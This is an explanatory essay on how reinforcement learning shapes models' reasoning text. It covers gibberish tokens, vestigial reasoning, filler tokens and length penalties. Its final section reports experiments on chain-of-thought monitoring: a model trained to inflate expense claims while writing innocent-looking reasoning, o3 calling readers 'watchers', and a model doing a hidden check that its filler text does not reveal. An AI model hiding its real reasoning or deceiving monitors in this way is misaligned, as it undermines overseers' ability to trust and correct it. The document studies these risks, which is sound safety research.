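*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, describes a related problem. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it declined early in reinforcement learning. It could increase later, especially on long software-engineering tasks, when some answers containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them.

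This explanation is incomplete, because training also penalises gibberish in the answers that fail.

Chance can still temporarily raise the probability of a very rare token, because its updates vary so much in size. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million at prefixes where the average advantage is +0.4. When the model writes it, its logit rises by about 0.4 times the learning rate, on average. About a million other samples offset this rise by each lowering the logit a tiny amount. A developer who looks only at answers with gibberish will mostly see it being reinforced, even though the average update across all samples is zero.

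Clipping may also have contributed. Meta trained without a KL penalty and used rollouts up to 100 training steps old. As gibberish becomes less likely, its probability ratio on old rollouts can fall below the lower clipping limit, where only updates that raise its probability take effect. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require comparing runs with and without the lower limit.

Meta stopped the increase by rejecting every rollout that contained a suspicious token. A token counted as suspicious if it was among the rarer entries in the vocabulary and the model had given it a probability below about one in a million. Rejecting these rollouts removes the large upward updates that could make such tokens common.

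The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Zyphra, 2026) examines where gibberish comes from. Stray foreign characters and unused vocabulary entries interrupted otherwise coherent reasoning, which mostly continued as if they weren't there. The model was unusually uncertain at these points. The three most likely tokens had a median combined probability of about 0.7, and the most likely was often "the". Much of the remaining probability was spread over a huge number of very unlikely tokens, and the sampler occasionally picked one.

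Longer answers are more likely to contain such accidents. In Zyphra's most degraded test checkpoint, 19.9% of answers contained flagged tokens. If a typical answer had 17,600 tokens, roughly the median in the first stage of reinforcement learning, one flagged token in 80,000 would be enough to produce that percentage.

Zyphra then used min-p sampling, which discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. With a threshold of 0.00001, the share of flagged answers fell to 0.1%. This is good evidence that the gibberish came from the extreme tail of the distribution. If the model had learned to rely on such tokens, it would have given them higher probabilities, and min-p sampling would not have discarded them.

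Like Meta's developers, Zyphra's found that gibberish was likely to reinforce itself when it appeared in successful answers. Sampling accidents explain how stray tokens first appear, but a lasting increase in their frequency still requires chance or a bias. Zyphra's developers recommend passing the trainer a record of which tokens the min-p filter discarded, since the filter would otherwise create a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer.

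### Removing the reasoning

If reasoning is vestigial, a model should do about as well without it. Arditi tested this on a model trained to judge loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. With its usual reasoning, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time. Arditi then forced it to give a recommendation immediately.

| Condition | Decisions that followed the rule |
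| --- | --- |
| With reasoning | 99.5% |
| No reasoning, original prompt asking for reasoning | 73.6% |
| No reasoning, prompt asking only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar format. Changing the prompt recovered 7.7 points, so the format explains part of the loss. But if guessing follows the rule half the time, the model kept only 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing. The reasoning may still have helped the model follow the rule, perhaps by including an indirect sign of the applicant's nationality that the model used later.

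Deleting text from a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy even when the content is useless. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained Qwen3-235B to reason about two questions in turn, rewarding only the second answer. To test whether the model would hide work on the second question in its reasoning about the first, they penalised any visible sign of such work. The model answered the second question correctly 96.5% of the time. Deleting the first passage of reasoning lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored the original accuracy.

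Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and forced the model to answer. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose also describes as a 36% increase in wrong answers. The two figures agree if the 36% means percentage points and accuracy fell from about 68% to 32%.

Jose concludes that the illegible text contributed to performance. But the cut also removed any legible reasoning that came later and left the model with less reasoning overall. Cutting legible answers at the same point would show how much of the drop in performance came from stopping early.

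Jose's other test avoids this problem. QwQ answered each question 100 times, and Jose compared each answer's legibility with its correctness. The correlation averaged 0.061 across questions, so illegible reasoning worked about as well as legible reasoning on the same question. This counts against the idea that the model had invented a more effective private language, and fits a style that is nearly uncorrelated with reward, which the reward would do little to favor or discourage.

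The illegible text may still have been useful, because the correlation was measured across whole answers and not between alternative continuations of the same prefix. If QwQ becomes illegible mainly when it is already struggling, the text's benefit could offset the lower chance of success and leave a correlation near zero.

### Temperature, KL penalties and length budgets

In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers in the SPAR programme tried to produce illegible reasoning. They used GRPO to train models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, typically with 128 questions per step and five rollouts per question.

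| Training condition | Effect on the reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature 1.5 with an entropy bonus | Nonsense tokens spread while accuracy held steady or rose |
| Temperature 1.3, or no entropy bonus | Little or no nonsense on grade-school problems |
| Reward for moving away from the starting model | Repeated junk, often after a correct solution |
| The same reward at temperature 0.3 | Often fully legible |
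| Budget of 50 tokens | Short, empty statements that hit the target length |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes a token that was a million times less likely than the top choice only ten thousand times less likely. With a large vocabulary, such rare tokens can together receive substantial probability, and the entropy bonus strengthens this effect.

The models seemed to learn to ignore the nonsense. The coherent steps between the odd tokens still contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. When the researchers trained a model without an entropy bonus, at temperature 1.5 and on a more varied set of about 64,000 problems, some nonsense remained even when they sampled at temperature 1. Most of it replaced filler, such as the words that open a sentence, where the choice is between words like "So" and "Thus".

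Some odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred in independent runs with different random seeds. If chance alone had selected them, the words would usually differ between runs. The starting model may already have made these tokens slightly more likely than other nonsense, or training may have pushed towards them systematically. Comparing their probabilities before training would help distinguish between these explanations.

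The junk text produced by rewarding distance from the starting model is easier to explain, because unusual tokens are correlated with that reward. Adding them after the solution increases the distance without spoiling the answer. This junk is therefore not an example of drift in wording that doesn't affect reward. The temperature results are more relevant, but developers rarely train at a temperature of 1.5, and the study used small models.

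### Filler that helps a model compute

Meaningless text sometimes improves accuracy. Baherwani and colleagues asked 13 models to answer arithmetic problems either immediately or after a fixed sequence of filler. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 70.6% to 77.9%. It did not help every model, and the best filler differed between models and tasks.

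The benefit of filler doesn't have to come from extra work on the problem. In one test with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when researchers prevented the model from using any information about the question while processing the filler. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention or put it in a more suitable mode for answering.

Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning would teach Qwen3-235B to use filler better. The model wrote its own filler, but only the answer tokens received an advantage. On multiplication, it settled within about 30 steps on military alphabet words, colours and fruits, and almost stopped using several other kinds. The rate at which at least one of eight attempts was right was only 1.07 percentage points higher with filler than without it, and training produced no lasting benefit from filler at test time.

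This result is some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can create strong preferences among nearly useless wordings. The filler tokens' scores had a weight of zero, so ordinary credit for a successful answer cannot explain the change. It must have come through the model parameters that filler and answers share. On a different arithmetic task, the preferences were still shifting late in training. Repeating the runs with new seeds would show whether training favors the same kinds of filler each time, which would suggest a systematic effect, or whether the preferred filler varies by chance.

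### Length penalties

A commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that useless reasoning would survive if developers penalised length, rewarded only outcomes and tested the model on familiar tasks. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove useless reasoning, but warned that the penalty might also teach a model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer words.

A length penalty gives useless text a negative correlation with reward, but the size of the effect depends on how long the text is. If every 10,000 extra tokens reduced reward by 0.1, a useless passage of 500 tokens would reduce it by 0.005. In the running example, training would have to average over about 48,000 rollouts for the expected update against that passage to be as large as the noise. For a single useless token, which would reduce reward by 0.00001, it would take about 12 billion rollouts. If an odd word replaces an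 ordinary word of the same length, the penalty has no effect on it.

Zyphra's results fit this calculation, since single stray tokens appeared even though it rewarded shorter correct answers throughout the reasoning stages. Meta penalised overlong answers in mathematics and programming contests but apparently not in software engineering, where gibberish increased most. This supports the commenter's argument, although the software tasks were also much longer, with up to 128 turns.

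A poorly chosen length reward can add filler to a model's reasoning. A commenter on the SPAR study trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to forecast events and found that its reasoning became shorter. The commenter then rewarded it for staying within 200 tokens of a 1,000-token target, and the text became strange. Targets around 1,600 tokens produced complete nonsense, while a looser target of 600 tokens, plus or minus 400, left the reasoning normal. This is an anecdote without surviving logs, but the mechanism is plausible because a model with nothing useful to add can still earn reward by writing more.

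### Reading reasoning to check a model

Developers read models' reasoning to look for cheating, deception and other unwanted behaviour. Useless text makes this harder because a plausible explanation may have little to do with the model's decision. In one experiment described under Biddulph's post, a researcher rewarded a model for claiming more money in expenses but penalised it for stating a plan to lie. The model inflated its claims while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and it still inflated them when the researcher deleted the reasoning.

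Odd wording can also carry information. In some passages, o3 used "watchers" to mean people who might read its reasoning, so a reader who dismissed every unusual word as noise could miss a warning sign. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reports that, in one comparison, monitors detected behaviour better from o3's reasoning than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although Claude's prose was much cleaner. OpenAI also found that o3 reasoned more about its own situation as reinforcement learning continued, which developers would want to notice.

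A model's reasoning text can look clean or harmless without showing the important computation. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to withhold the result if it was odd. Without written reasoning, the model correctly withheld 33.5% of the odd results. With the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, it withheld 44.5%, and its multiplication was as accurate as without the instruction to withhold. Nothing in the filler showed that the model was checking whether the result was odd.

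Min-p sampling removes stray tokens without rewarding any particular account of the model's thinking. Rewarding readable reasoning would make its style correlated with reward, so training could favour text that reassures a reader whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.
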